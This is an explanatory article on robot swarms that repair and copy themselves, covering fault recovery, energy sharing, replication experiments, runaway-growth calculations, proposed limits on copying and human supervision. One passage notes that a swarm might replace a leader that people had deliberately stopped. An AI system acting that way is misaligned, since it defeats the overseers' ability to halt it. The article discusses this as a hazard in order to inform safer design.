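Mathews and colleagues showed this on real robots joined in a Y shape. They injected a fault into the brain, and its three neighbours detached and merged into a shape as close as possible to the original. The researchers then made another unit fail. The robot dropped the part of its body containing the failed unit and recruited two new robots to restore the Y.

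Nobody steered the robots during the repair, but they followed rules that people had written for this shape and task. A different shape or task may need different rules, and the simplest fallback is for all the units to separate and start again. The heartbeat detects only total failure, so each unit has to find its own partial faults and report them up the tree.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* describes a later design from the same Brussels laboratory that needs no physical connections. Each robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one, with a map of the structure it should help to form and, where the mission requires it, the mission's goals. When groups meet, one brain can give up its position and join the other group. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and keeps the same structure and goals, since every robot started with what a leader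 needs.

The researchers tested the design on up to 12 e-pucks and small quadrotor drones, in five missions with at least five trials each. The robots completed every trial without an outside positioning system or control station. In one mission, a group that was missing a robot split in two. One part waited while the other followed landmarks to the lost robot and brought it back. Recovering a working robot that has lost contact, as this group did, is a more realistic aim for current swarms than repairing a broken one.

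Designers programmed the goals and the range of possible behaviours in advance. A successor that keeps the old goals will also keep any mistakes in them, and the group might replace a leader that people had stopped on purpose. Relying on a leader also causes delay. In the design by Mathews and colleagues, a message takes 100 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring units. A ten-unit robot whose farthest unit was five steps from the brain needed up to a second to react, so a robot that repairs itself by adding units can become slower to respond.

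### Sharing energy to finish a task

A swarm can keep its task going by helping weak robots before it has to abandon them. Timmis and colleagues tried this in their simulated beacon task, where robots with too little energy to move could still signal, which held the swarm in place. Each of the ten robots started with 5,000 joules and needed at least 500 to move. After 100 seconds, the team cut the energy of one to five robots to 500 joules and let the healthy robots recharge them.

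In the simplest method, the nearest healthy robot had to donate up to 1,500 joules. Three full donations would take a robot from 5,000 joules to the 500-joule limit, even if it used no energy itself. The swarm reached the beacon with one or two weak robots but not with three or more. With three, half of the swarm had fallen to the limit by 900 seconds, so the repairs had caused more robots to fail.

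The team then divided each donation among three robots. This reduced the drain when few robots needed help, but the donors got in one another's way as they tried to reach the weak robots. With three or more weak robots, the swarm again failed to reach the beacon.

The third method copies the granuloma, a structure in which immune cells surround infected cells and stop the infection from spreading. A weak robot signals how much energy it needs, and robots within range reply with their positions and energy levels. The weak robot stops signalling once it has found enough energy, so the number of donors depends on how much it needs. The donors surround the weak robot and recharge it, while the others treat the cluster as an obstacle and continue towards the beacon. On real robots, green lights would signal the others to ignore the cluster.

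With this method, the swarm reached the beacon even when half of its robots were short of energy, and its average energy stayed above the limit. These results come from ten simulated runs per condition. The team left tests on physical e-pucks to future work.

### Returning early or shutting down on the spot

Where robots cannot repair one another, a swarm can still control when and where a failing robot stops. O'Keeffe compared two policies in open and corridor versions of the simulated foraging arena. Under early return, a robot flagged by the detector drives back to base for maintenance or replacement. If it breaks down on the way, it stays there and nobody replaces it. Under shutdown, a flagged robot stops where it is, its load is lost, and a replacement starts from base. If the flagged robot is already at base, someone removes it.

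O'Keeffe first gave the swarm a perfect detector and varied the condition score (1 is perfect) at which it flagged a robot. Early return usually worked best with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. Shutdown worked about equally well at any threshold from 0.3 to 0.6. Above that it got worse, because the swarm abandoned more robots, which blocked the corridors and formed clusters in the open arena. Sending in replacements made the problem worse by adding robots that could also get stuck.

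O'Keeffe then used the antibody model to detect faults, because a real swarm would have to rely on an imperfect detector. The table shows how much more or less the swarm collected with early return than with shutdown. In one comparison, both policies use the antibody model. In the other, early return still uses it, but shutdown has a perfect detector set to its best limit.

| Setting | Robots | Compared with shutdown, same detector | Compared with ideally timed shutdown |
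|---|---|---|---|
| Open, position known | 5 | +64% | −6% |
| Open, position known | 10 | +110% | −3% |
| Open, position known | 20 | +137% | +6% |
| Open, chain to base | 5 | −60% | −78% |
| Open, chain to base | 10 | +109% | −1% |
| Open, chain to base | 20 | +209% | +3% |
| Corridors, position known | 5 | +76% | −16% |
| Corridors, position known | 10 | +65% | −1% |
| Corridors, position known | 20 | +96% | +20% |
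| Corridors, chain to base | 10 | +950% | +50% |
| Corridors, chain to base | 20 | +100% | +16% |

When both strategies used the same detector, early return beat shutdown in ten of the 11 settings. That comparison favours early return, because the antibody model typically flagged worn motors at a point that suits early return but is too early for shutdown. The other comparison favours shutdown by giving it a perfect detector, which no real swarm has. Early return still collected more in five settings and came within 6% in four others. The 950% gain probably reflects how little a swarm collects once its corridors are blocked more than the strength of early return.

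The clear exception is a swarm of five robots that need a chain of contact with base. Five robots are too few to maintain the chain, so they spread to the limit of their range and get stuck. Shutdown then has an accidental advantage, because each replacement starts from base and can work for a while using the contact the stuck robots still provide. In the corridors, five such robots typically collected nothing even without faults, so O'Keeffe made no comparison there. Five robots that knew their own position also did 16% worse in the corridors than with ideally timed shutdown.

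Early return keeps robots that shutdown would abandon. But O'Keeffe assumed that maintenance at base always worked, and the arena was only 10 m across. Robots that travel farther need an earlier warning. By O'Keeffe's formulas, a robot whose motors wear at the fastest simulated rate could drive about 35 m while their condition fell from 0.75 to 0.35, by which point it would barely move. Real motors wear far more slowly, but in a long tunnel the same limit could leave robots stranded. Early return moves the repair to safer ground, but people or service robots still have to be able to reach the base and do the work.

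### How a repair can create a new hazard

A repair that stops halfway can leave the robot worse off than the fault did. In the Truss Link experiment, the robot attached the spare link before it released the dead one, which is the safer order. The dead link was also the only one the frame could do without. A free-standing frame with four joints needs at least six bars to keep its shape, and the dead link, which served as a walking stick, was the seventh. The demonstration relied on a link detaching when its battery ran low, but if one of the other six did the same, the tetrahedron could collapse.

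The marXbots separate before they join up again, so for a while there are several robots, each with its own brain. If the merger fails, each piece can still act on its own, but it might be too small for the task or might drop something that the whole robot was carrying. In Wyder and colleagues' work, the operator gave up when they could not rebuild a triangle within the filmed area. A robot without an operator would need a safe position in which to stop and its own limit on attempts, because it could otherwise use up its battery on a repair that cannot succeed.

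A repaired body may also no longer match the program that controls it. Each of Wyder and colleagues' automatic movement programs works only with a particular arrangement of links. The software also assigns links their places in the body in order of identity number. Suppose a robot has links 11 to 17, with link 17 as the walking stick, and a new link numbered 5 replaces link 17. If the software sorts the links again, link 5 takes the first place and every other link moves down by one. A command for the walking stick would then go to link 16, which holds up the frame.

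The design by Mathews and colleagues reduces this danger because the brain sends general commands, such as to move away from an object, and each unit works out what its own wheels should do. The map changes whenever units join or leave, but after a merger it is briefly wrong until the message reaches the brain. It includes a partial fault only if the faulty unit has detected it. Joints can fail even when the map is correct. When a Truss Link robot gains links, its weight grows faster than the strength of its magnetic joints, and structures with more than four link ends at one joint are more likely to fail.

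The nearest source of parts for a repair may be a working robot. A Truss Link's magnets attach to any other link end that comes close enough. After one fall, a link rolled down the slope and joined the others in a new place, which turned the triangle into a star. The joints carry no data, so a link cannot use them to check the condition of its new neighbour. A robot could therefore take a healthy link from another robot or add a failing one to its own body.

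Energy can go to the wrong robot in the same way. The methods that Timmis and colleagues tested rely on each robot's own report of how much energy it needs, so a hostile robot, or one with a faulty battery gauge, could drain its neighbours one after another. Capping how much a robot can receive and letting donors refuse when their own charge is low would contain the damage.

Taking parts from other robots also makes a wrong diagnosis more harmful. When most of a swarm is worn, O'Keeffe's antibody model can flag the few good robots as faulty. Under early return, a healthy robot flagged by mistake loses some working time and drives out again, but if other robots took it apart, the swarm would lose one of its best members to repair its worst. The swarm should therefore need much stronger evidence to dismantle a robot than to send one home.

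## Self-replication: what has been built and whether it could run away

A swarm that builds new robots can grow past its original size, which repair alone cannot do, and the growth can speed up if the new robots can also build robots. Engineers see uses for this in construction and on the Moon, where a small first shipment could become a large workforce. The danger is that people might lose control of the number of robots. Existing machines are a long way from either outcome, because all of them have assembled their copies from finished modules or living cells that people supplied.

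### Copying, assembling, repairing and manufacturing

Self-replication, in which a machine builds another of its own kind, overlaps with several processes that do not have the same consequences:

- Self-assembly happens when loose parts join into a structure by themselves. No earlier machine of that kind has to do the building.
- Self-repair restores a machine that already exists, as when the Truss Link robot swapped its dead link.
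- A robot factory makes robots but not factories. If it makes ten robots a day, it still makes ten a day after a year, however many robots have left it.

In *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a Cornell University news release, the roboticist Hod Lipson described self-replication as a continuum. Lipson and the mathematician Bryant Adams pointed out that it also depends on surroundings, giving the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space. Some engineers reserve the word self-reproduction for copying that allows variation. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, use self-replication for copying with or without variation, and treat variation as a separate danger.

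### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. To do so, a machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself. If that plan had to include a complete description of itself, that description would need its own description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, list the four components of the scheme as a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint that describes the other three. The process runs as follows:

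1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the blueprint and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from available parts.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the blueprint symbol by symbol without acting on it.
3. The controller places the duplicate in the new machine and releases it.

The blueprint does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it as it stands. Living cells also use their DNA in two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as something to copy. Von Neumann had this idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

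The scheme has two consequences for safety. The constructor can build whatever the blueprint describes, so with a longer blueprint the same machine could produce tools, vehicles or weapons as well as copies of itself. Also, when the copier makes a mistake in the blueprint, the next machine inherits the mistake and passes it on. Most mistakes would break the machine, but one that made it copy itself faster would spread.

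### Closure: how much of itself a machine can make

Von Neumann imagined a self-replicating machine surrounded by spare parts, but a real one needs a source for those parts. Closure is the degree to which a machine can make itself from raw matter instead of receiving finished parts. A machine with full closure would make every kind of part it contains, including the parts of its manufacturing tools.

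Engineers often measure closure by mass. If a machine can make a share *c* of its own mass and people supply the rest, each tonne they supply yields 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of new machines. That is ten tonnes at 90% closure and 100 tonnes at 99%. For safety, the type of part matters more than its weight. A one-tonne machine that can make everything except its one-gram computer chip has almost perfect closure by mass, but it cannot make a working copy without the chip.

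A self-replicating machine also needs energy and control. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse wrote about the *Rahmen*, or frame, of a self-reproducing system. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of such machines, explains that the frame includes everything the surroundings must provide, such as raw materials, energy, information, finished parts and tools. Zuse judged a machine more autonomous when it needed a simpler frame. He began building an automatic assembly machine as a first step but abandoned it in 1974.

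The history's next chapter, *The Next Evolution*, describes a trade-off that applies to every case below. Simple machines are the easiest replicators to build, but they are the least able to spread because they can copy themselves only in surroundings that handle most of the process. A machine that controls more of the process itself could copy itself in more places, but it has to be far more complex.

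A group of machines could also achieve closure together. The same chapter describes a hypothetical group of thousands or millions of different machines that together make all their own parts, though no single machine could copy itself. This would suit a swarm, but few existing projects use this decentralised design. 3D printing does not yet solve the problem either, because printers cannot in general produce a complete robot, with its electronics, motors and power source, without help.

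### Machines that have made copies

Several projects have produced a physical copy or simulated one. They can be compared by which parts people supplied, what controlled the copying, and how many generations followed.

#### Cornell's cubes

Early replicators were simple. One was a set of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone pushed them. A later robot made of Lego parts built a copy of itself from four subsystems that people had assembled beforehand. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* notes that the robot followed lines on the floor and that the copy's controller already held the same program as the original's. People had therefore done the job of the copier in von Neumann's scheme.

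Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, built a robot from four identical cubes. Each cube was about 10 cm wide and contained a motor, a computer and the complete program for copying. Magnets on its faces let it attach to other cubes and release them. Each cube could also swivel along a diagonal, so a stack could bend over.

The stack began copying itself by bending down and setting its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then picked up new ones from feeding stations and stacked them on top of it. A stack cannot reach over another stack of its own height, so the half-built copy also bent to help complete itself. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

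Nobody steered the cubes, but they drew power through contacts in the table, and the experimenters had to keep refilling the feeding stations. The cubes came ready-made, with motors and electronics inside. The robot could arrange them but could not make any part of one, so it had no closure in materials.

#### MIT's modular swarm

The Cornell robot only copied itself. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes robots intended to multiply so they can finish a building job faster. They move like inchworms over a lattice of open blocks, each about 10 cm wide, and add more blocks to it. The robots are made of similar blocks plus motors, grippers, batteries and computers.

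Their argument for copying is based on how building time grows with the size of the structure. A single robot building a cube 2<sup>*N*</sup> blocks wide has to place 2<sup>3*N*</sup> blocks, and its average trip grows with the width of the cube, so the total time grows as 2<sup>4*N*</sup>. If 2<sup>*N*</sup> robots share the work, the time grows only as 2<sup>3*N*</sup>. For a cube 64 blocks wide, 64 robots would be roughly 64 times as fast as one. Copying takes comparatively little time because the number of robots can double in each round.

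Central software plans everything. At each stage, it compares having a robot build the structure, build another robot of the same size, or build a larger one that can carry more, and picks the combination that finishes soonest. In the team's published example, the software could use at most four small robots, two medium ones and one large one, and it planned with a finite stock of finished modules. The robots receive their tasks when they return to a pickup station.

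The team demonstrated self-replication only in simulation. They built a real robot, but Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld report in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that its magnetic joints were too weak for it to build another. The MIT group's newer design, presented in 2024, joins the modules with solder, which small heaters melt. Each joint takes about six minutes to form.

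With this design, one real robot assembled another from eight modules. A person fed in each module by hand, a central computer planned the movements, and the new robot needed a wired power supply during construction. When the first robot could no longer reach, the half-built one moved into a better position, much as the Cornell stack did. The two robots then worked together on a short beam that could carry one robot's weight.

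The newer robot is not yet reliable enough to work unattended. When Smith and colleagues walked it back and forth over a row of blocks, it failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because it could not detect a bad step. If each step independently has a 7.1% chance of failing, the robot has a 48% chance of completing ten steps to fetch a part.

#### Xenobots

Xenobots, the balls of frog cells that can heal their own wounds, copy themselves in a different way. Each contains about 3,000 cells and swims by beating tiny hairs on its surface. Kriegman and colleagues put 12 of them in a dish 6 cm wide, among about 60,000 loose stem cells from frog embryos. As the xenobots swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could grow together and, within five days, become new swimming xenobots.

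The researchers also left loose cells alone at the same range of densities to test whether the parents were necessary. No offspring formed, which ruled out self-assembly. Yet the xenobots have no parts that correspond to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and blueprint. The loose cells already contain everything needed to form a swimming ball, and the parents only have to bring them together.

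The copying stopped after one generation of offspring in four of the five trials and after two in the fifth. Each generation had fewer and smaller members than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

To extend the process, the researchers used a computer program that tested body shapes in simulation and kept those whose descendants lasted longest. The program found a C-shape, whose opening collects loose cells. The researchers cut real xenobots into this shape by hand, and three trials produced two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the shortest trial early.

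The offspring of the C-shaped xenobots were ordinary balls that inherited none of the redesign. The parents therefore did not strictly copy themselves, and the gain came from the larger first generation. People also did much of the work between generations, preparing fresh loose cells from dozens of embryos, moving the offspring to clean dishes with a pipette, and choosing the 12 largest as the next parents. A dish of 60,000 cells contains enough material for only 20 xenobots of the original size.

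Kriegman and colleagues also simulated xenobots that moved tiny wires and sometimes completed electrical circuits by accident. The simulation regularly replaced the loose cells and divided the offspring between new dishes. Even with an unlimited supply of cells, the number of lights that the xenobots had switched on grew with the square of time. That is faster than a fixed number of machines could manage, but much slower than exponential growth.

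#### Robotic budding

The newest case is from Columbia University, where Lipson now works. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that collects spare modules, shapes them into a second robot on its own body and then releases it. Each of the identical modules contains two motors, a battery and a small computer. It has two triangular halves with magnets at the ends and can fold from a flat shape into a three-dimensional one. Three modules make a robot the team calls a trilobite, and five make one it calls a seal.

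In simplified notation, the team's equation for the process is:

$$\text{robot}(A) + B \;\xrightarrow{\text{collect}}\; \text{robot}(A \cup B) \;\xrightarrow{\text{separate}}\; \text{robot}(A) + \text{robot}(B)$$

*A* is the set of modules in the parent, and *B* is an equal-sized set of loose modules from the surroundings. The expression robot(*A*) means a connected robot made of the modules in *A*, and a plus sign means that two things are physically separate. In the collecting stage, the parent picks up the loose modules one by one, and they fold into shape while still attached. This produces one connected body twice the parent's original size. In the separating stage, programmed movements pull the body apart at the right joints.

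For the result to count as a copy, both robots must have the right number of modules, connected in the right pattern. Zhang and colleagues note that this condition is not sufficient, because a flat group of modules can have the same connections as the folded robot. They also wanted to record where each module ended up, so they defined a provenance index:

$$\sigma = \frac{a + b}{2n}$$

Here *a* is the number of original modules still in the parent, *b* is the number of collected modules in the offspring, and the denominator is the total number of modules in the two robots, with *n* each. For the seal, all five original modules stayed in the parent and all five new ones went into the offspring, so σ = (5 + 5)/10 = 1. If each robot had ended up with one module from the other's set, σ would have been 0.8. If the doubled body had split into halves with equal shares of old and new modules, as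 some cells do when they divide, σ would have been 0.5.

The Cornell stack gave one of its own cubes to its copy. If it replaced that cube with a new one and kept its other three, its index would be (3 + 3)/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the parent gives none of its own parts to the copy, though a failed separation could still damage it. The index does not measure whether the copy works or can copy itself.

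A human operator steered the parent while it collected modules, using commands for a forward step, a left turn and a right turn. The operator also judged by eye whether each module had attached, because the robot had no sensor for this. The separation then ran as a programmed sequence, and afterwards the operator drove the offspring through several turns. Zhang and colleagues reported one success for each body shape, not a success rate. The offspring has the same hardware as its parent, but nobody has tested whether it can make a third robot.

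#### The cases side by side

| Machine | What people supplied | What steered the copying | Generations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's cubes (2005) | Finished cubes, and power through the table | The program in each cube | One |
| MIT's swarm (2022) | A finite stock of finished modules | Central software | None in hardware; simulated copying |
| MIT's soldered robots (2024) | Finished modules, by hand, and power | A central computer | One |
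| Xenobots (2021) | Loose stem cells and clean dishes | Nothing inside the dish; people between generations | One or two; up to four from C-shaped parents |
| Robotic budding (2026) | Finished modules with batteries | A human operator, then a programmed separation | One, once for each body shape |

Over twenty-one years, the electromechanical robots' body shapes have become more varied and their joints stronger, but the robots still start from finished modules and make none of their own components. The Columbia robot needed more human steering than the Cornell cubes did because it had to find loose modules on an open floor instead of taking them from fixed positions.

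### The runaway argument

The fear of runaway copying predates all of these machines. Ellery and Eiben distinguish two dangers, which are uncontrolled growth in numbers and unwanted changes in what the machines look like and do. They describe the growth as a large-scale version of "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume their surroundings. The argument that growth could run away needs four premises:

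1. Copying is complete. Each copy can do everything its parent did to make it, so the line does not end with the copy.
2. Parts are available in the open. The machines can find materials and energy without anyone supplying them.
3. Copying needs no permission. No person or outside signal has to start or approve it.
4. Copying outpaces loss. The machines make copies faster than they break down or people remove them.

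If all four conditions hold, the population grows by a roughly constant factor each generation until the machines run out of something they need. If copying is incomplete, growth stops after a few generations. If people supply the parts, the rate of delivery limits growth.

#### A growth calculation

Ellery and Eiben are designing a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from lunar materials. They calculate its numbers with the formula

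$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (1+r)^i$$

where *r* is the number of copies each machine makes per generation and *m* is the number of generations. With two copies per generation and 13 generations, they get about two million.

The formula adds up the population after every generation, so it counts surviving machines repeatedly. The final population is only the last term, 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million. The conclusion is much the same, but it depends on every machine copying itself in every generation. If each machine made two copies once and then stopped, the total after 13 generations would be 16,383, about a hundredth as many.

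Losses change the result even more. Suppose ten machines each make two copies per generation, and a fixed share of all the machines is then lost.

| Share lost in each generation | Growth factor per generation | Machines after 13 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | about 1,900 |
| 60% | 1.2 | about 110 |
| 70% | 0.9 | two or three |

If each machine makes *r* copies per generation, the population dies out if it keeps losing more than *r*/(1 + *r*) of its machines, originals and copies together, in each generation. That threshold is two thirds for machines that make two copies each and half for machines that make one. A fault rate that would ruin an ordinary robot fleet might therefore not stop a replicating one.

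People who remove machines face a further difficulty, because they can usually remove a fixed number of machines, not a fixed share. If a team can remove 100 machines per generation and each machine makes two copies, the team can hold a population of 50 steady. A population of 51 grows to 53, 59, 77, 131 and 293 over the next five generations. Early action therefore matters more than the size of the eventual response.

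Supply is a much stronger constraint. At the Cornell robot's speed of one copy every two and a half minutes, the number of robots could double 24 times in an hour, to about 17 million, which would take 67 million cubes. If the experimenters supplied 100 cubes an hour, they would get at most 25 new robots an hour, however many robots were waiting.

#### Which premises the machines meet

| Machine | Complete copying | Parts in the open | No permission needed | Outpaces loss |
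|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's cubes | Plausible, since every cube holds the program | No | Partly: no steering, but people feed them | Untested |
| MIT's soldered robots | Untested beyond the first copy | No | No | Untested |
| Xenobots | Only for a few generations | No | Partly: nobody steers, but people move the offspring | No |
| Robotic budding | Untested | No | No | Untested |

No machine in the table finds its parts in the open, which is the hardest premise to meet. A robot would need either nearly full closure or a world already full of compatible modules. The lunar machine is intended to come close to full closure, but it is still a concept. When Ellery and Eiben described the machine, they had nearly finished a 3D-printed electric motor but not a printed vacuum tube. They planned to use vacuum tubes instead of chips because the Moon has suitable materials for them.

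A smaller runaway is easier to imagine, because a warehouse or building site might hold hundreds of spare modules that robots could use. If a faulty planner ordered eight-module robots like MIT's to copy themselves without limit, they would turn a store of 800 modules into 100 robots and then run out of parts. This could block the site or use up spares that other robots needed for repair. The number of spare modules would limit the damage, provided that the robots could not dismantle working machines for more parts.

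### Limits on copying

Researchers have proposed several ways to make sure at least one premise fails. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey of the field, is a main source for these proposals. Ellery and Eiben recommend combining several limits, and compare this to the Royal Navy's layered defence against air attack, in which each layer has to stop whatever gets past the one before.

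#### A vital part that only people supply

The lunar machine would need salt from Earth to make magnets, silicone plastics and glass, among other things, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. If people stopped the shipments, the machines could not keep copying themselves. Ellery and Eiben propose a second cut-off on the Moon, where one central site would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material.

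This limit keeps the machines from finding everything they need in the open, and it works whether or not they obey commands. But it depends on the location, and Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars. A cut-off would also take time to work, because their chemistry recovers some of the salt for reuse. If the machines already had supplies for one more generation, their number could triple after people had decided to stop.

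Deliveries of the part also have to triple when the number of machines triples, and Ellery and Eiben expect central supply hubs to become bottlenecks. An operator under commercial pressure might then prefer a design that no longer needs the part. Cutting off the supply would not stop existing machines, which would continue to work until they wore out.

#### Instructions broadcast from outside

A machine could also be designed to carry no blueprint and to build only while it receives commands from a transmitter that people control. *More Recent Developments* reports that Freitas and Merkle favoured this kind of human control, with people regulating either the control system or the raw materials. Zuse had also suggested keeping information and control outside the machine, though his aim was to make it easier to build.

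In robotic budding, the modules respond to commands that the operator sends by radio, whereas each Cornell cube holds the whole program.

If machines can build copies only while receiving broadcast instructions, losing contact is safe because building stops. However, radio contact fails in the places where people most want self-maintaining swarms, such as caves and the deep sea. Operators would be tempted to store the instructions on board, which would remove this safeguard. A machine with enough memory could also record a broadcast and repeat it later.

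An attacker who took control of the transmitter could start the copying as easily as the owner could stop it. Ellery and Eiben suggest a related restriction, letting the machines receive messages but not send any to one another. This would prevent them from combining their computing power, but also from warning one another about faults, and most methods for diagnosing a swarm rely on such warnings.

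#### A cap on generations

Each machine could carry a counter set one lower than its parent's, and a machine with a counter of zero would not copy itself. Xenobots have a similar limit by accident, because their offspring shrink until they can no longer swim. The researchers regarded this limit as a defect and worked to raise it.

A cap on generations does not by itself limit the population much. If the original machine can keep making first-generation copies, the population keeps growing. At the Cornell robot's speed, with a cap of five generations and no limit on copies per machine, one robot could become about 55,000 in an hour, compared with 17 million without a cap. If each machine could make only two copies in its lifetime, the same cap would hold the total at 63.

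Every copy must also inherit a working counter. If one copy in a million lost its counter, a line of 16,383 machines would have about a 1.6% chance of producing at least one machine without a limit. That machine's descendants would inherit the fault and outnumber the rest. Repair could also defeat the limit, because a robot that replaced the module holding its counter might start again from the full number.

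The MIT planner used a simpler rule that capped the number of robots of each size. A cap on the total is easier for people to understand and check than a cap on generations, but it requires counting the robots. A central computer can do that. Without one, the robots would have to agree on the count, and they could get it wrong if the swarm split into groups that were out of contact.

#### No variation between copies

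Self-replicating systems can evolve if their copies vary. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, computer programs copied themselves with small errors. Faster programs emerged without anyone designing them, as did parasites that relied on their neighbours' code to copy themselves. A physical machine that evolved might escape any of the other limits, for example by changing to a design that did not need the part people supplied.

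In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a US technology think tank, published guidelines that advised against replicators able to evolve or to withstand mutation. Ellery and Eiben propose error detection and correction, which adds extra data to the blueprint so that a machine can find and correct copying errors. They would also freeze the settings of the machine's neural network before launch so that it could not learn new behaviour.

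Suppose a blueprint has a billion bits and copying corrupts one bit in a million. A plain copy would contain about 1,000 errors. If the machine stored each bit three times and took a majority vote, only about one copy in 330 would contain an error. Among 1.6 million machines, several thousand would still have faulty blueprints, so a large population would need much stronger error-correcting codes, which engineers know how to make. Correcting the blueprint does not prevent mistakes in building the body, but the next generation would not inherit those mistakes.

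This limit keeps the machines' behaviour from changing but doesn't stop their numbers from growing, since identical machines can multiply as fast as varied ones. It also makes every machine vulnerable to the same faults, and a detector that compares robots with one another is poor at noticing faults they all share. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the limit conflicts with the need to adjust the network somewhat after manufacture, because parts come out slightly different. A fixed design might not work at all, since the team behind a 1980 NASA study of lunar factories thought that any machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself.

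#### Copying in one controlled place

The last proposal lets robots evolve but controls where their bodies are made. *Triangle of Life* (Eiben, 2013) describes a system that would continuously produce new robots, limited only by its raw materials and the capacity of its "birth" mechanism. In a later concept, the EvoSphere, robots can combine their designs freely, but only one production centre can turn a design into a body. New robots then go to a nursery to learn to use their bodies, and only those that perform well may contribute to the next generation. People can stop all reproduction by shutting down the centre.

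Ellery and Eiben sort the options by where production happens and whether copies vary:

| | One production centre | Production anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | An ordinary factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| Varied copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

A production centre has a fixed capacity, so the population grows steadily instead of exponentially. This removes the main danger but also the main benefit, because exponential growth is the reason for sending a self-replicating machine to the Moon. Ellery and Eiben point out this loss and rely mainly on the two supply cut-offs and error correction instead, which leave the machines able to copy themselves. With production in one centre, the robots no longer copy themselves in the strict sense, and the centre is a factory that uses their designs.

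Shutting down the production centre leaves existing robots running, including any with dangerous designs, so people would still need a way to stop them. A single centre also limits replication only if the robots cannot build bodies elsewhere. Robots with magnetic modules, such as those at Columbia, can already assemble a new body on an open floor with a person steering. To limit these robots, the centre would have to control the supply of modules as well as their assembly.

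### Whether copying is the right thing to restrict

Freitas and Merkle concluded that people should not build physical replicators unless they are inherently safe, and that the law should forbid those that are not. Critics of this approach mostly agree that a free-living replicator would be dangerous, but they doubt that self-replication is a good way to identify dangerous machines.

Foresight Institute's *self replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary machines that can make the same range of products. One starts from a simple gas, and the other assembles ready-made blocks that the user buys. Only the block machine can copy itself, so a ban on self-replication would apply to it alone. But the gas machine can make the block machine, and would be more useful to a hostile government that wanted to build up an industry. The post concludes that self-replication is almost worthless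 as a test of the risk of accidents or abuse.

The example is a good objection to a rule based only on whether a machine can copy itself. It also supports the emphasis on closure, since the machine that uses gas is more dangerous because its owner needs so little from anyone else. It is less convincing about accidents, because neither imaginary machine can obtain its own feedstock, so neither could run away. The comparison leaves out the machine that people fear most, which is one that could.

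Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, two writers on nanotechnology, argued in 2004 that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory that stays in one place and cannot use natural resources could expand production quickly without being able to escape. They thought people should forbid anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but they considered weapons made with the same technology a more pressing concern, because the weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

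The argument is a reason to judge a robot swarm's design by all four premises together. The Cornell cubes copied themselves without steering but were harmless because they could not leave the table or find another cube. A swarm that could collect its own materials would deserve close control even if people had to approve every copy, because one software change could remove that requirement.

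## Supervising and stopping a swarm that repairs itself

Rules that require human approval, for copying or any other action, only work if people can communicate with the swarm. An operator cannot rely on giving orders to one robot in charge, because a swarm either has no leader or replaces a leader that fails. Orders and reports have to pass through many robots over intermittent links.

People may want to know what the swarm is doing, change its goal, or stop it, and each of these can fail while the others work. For example, an operator might see every robot on a map but be unable to stop them, or have a working stop signal but too little information to know when to use it.

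### Knowing what the swarm is doing

A swarm can do its job without anyone outside finding out. In a 2026 simulation study of inspection robots that lose communication, a decentralised swarm located its target in 347 of 400 runs under extreme conditions, but the result reached an outside receiver in only two. Someone waiting at that receiver could not have told the 345 unreported successes from the 53 failures.

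An operator in that position might needlessly send a second swarm into a dangerous place, or assume all was well while the robots shut one another down by mistake. The operator cannot request data from robots that are out of contact, so the robots have to carry or relay it out, which takes some of them away from the task.

A simulated patrol in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* had a milder version of this problem. With less bandwidth, the robots patrolled about as well, but in the case of 15 robots, two measures of how well the base station knew the situation worsened by 15% and 10%. The paper suggests that robots could choose next targets that keep them connected until they have exchanged news. This would leave them less free to go where they are needed for the patrol.

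### How many robots one person can follow

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise adequately. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal limit is impractical.

One study examined the effects of changes in swarm size, which occur when robots fail or replacements arrive. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer reported its colour and rated the mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by at most two drones between clips. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 that changed by up to 16.

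Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but they did affect how hard the task felt. Compared with clips where the number had stayed the same, people tended to report equal or higher workload after a small decrease, and equal or lower workload after a small increase. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences in workload faded, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

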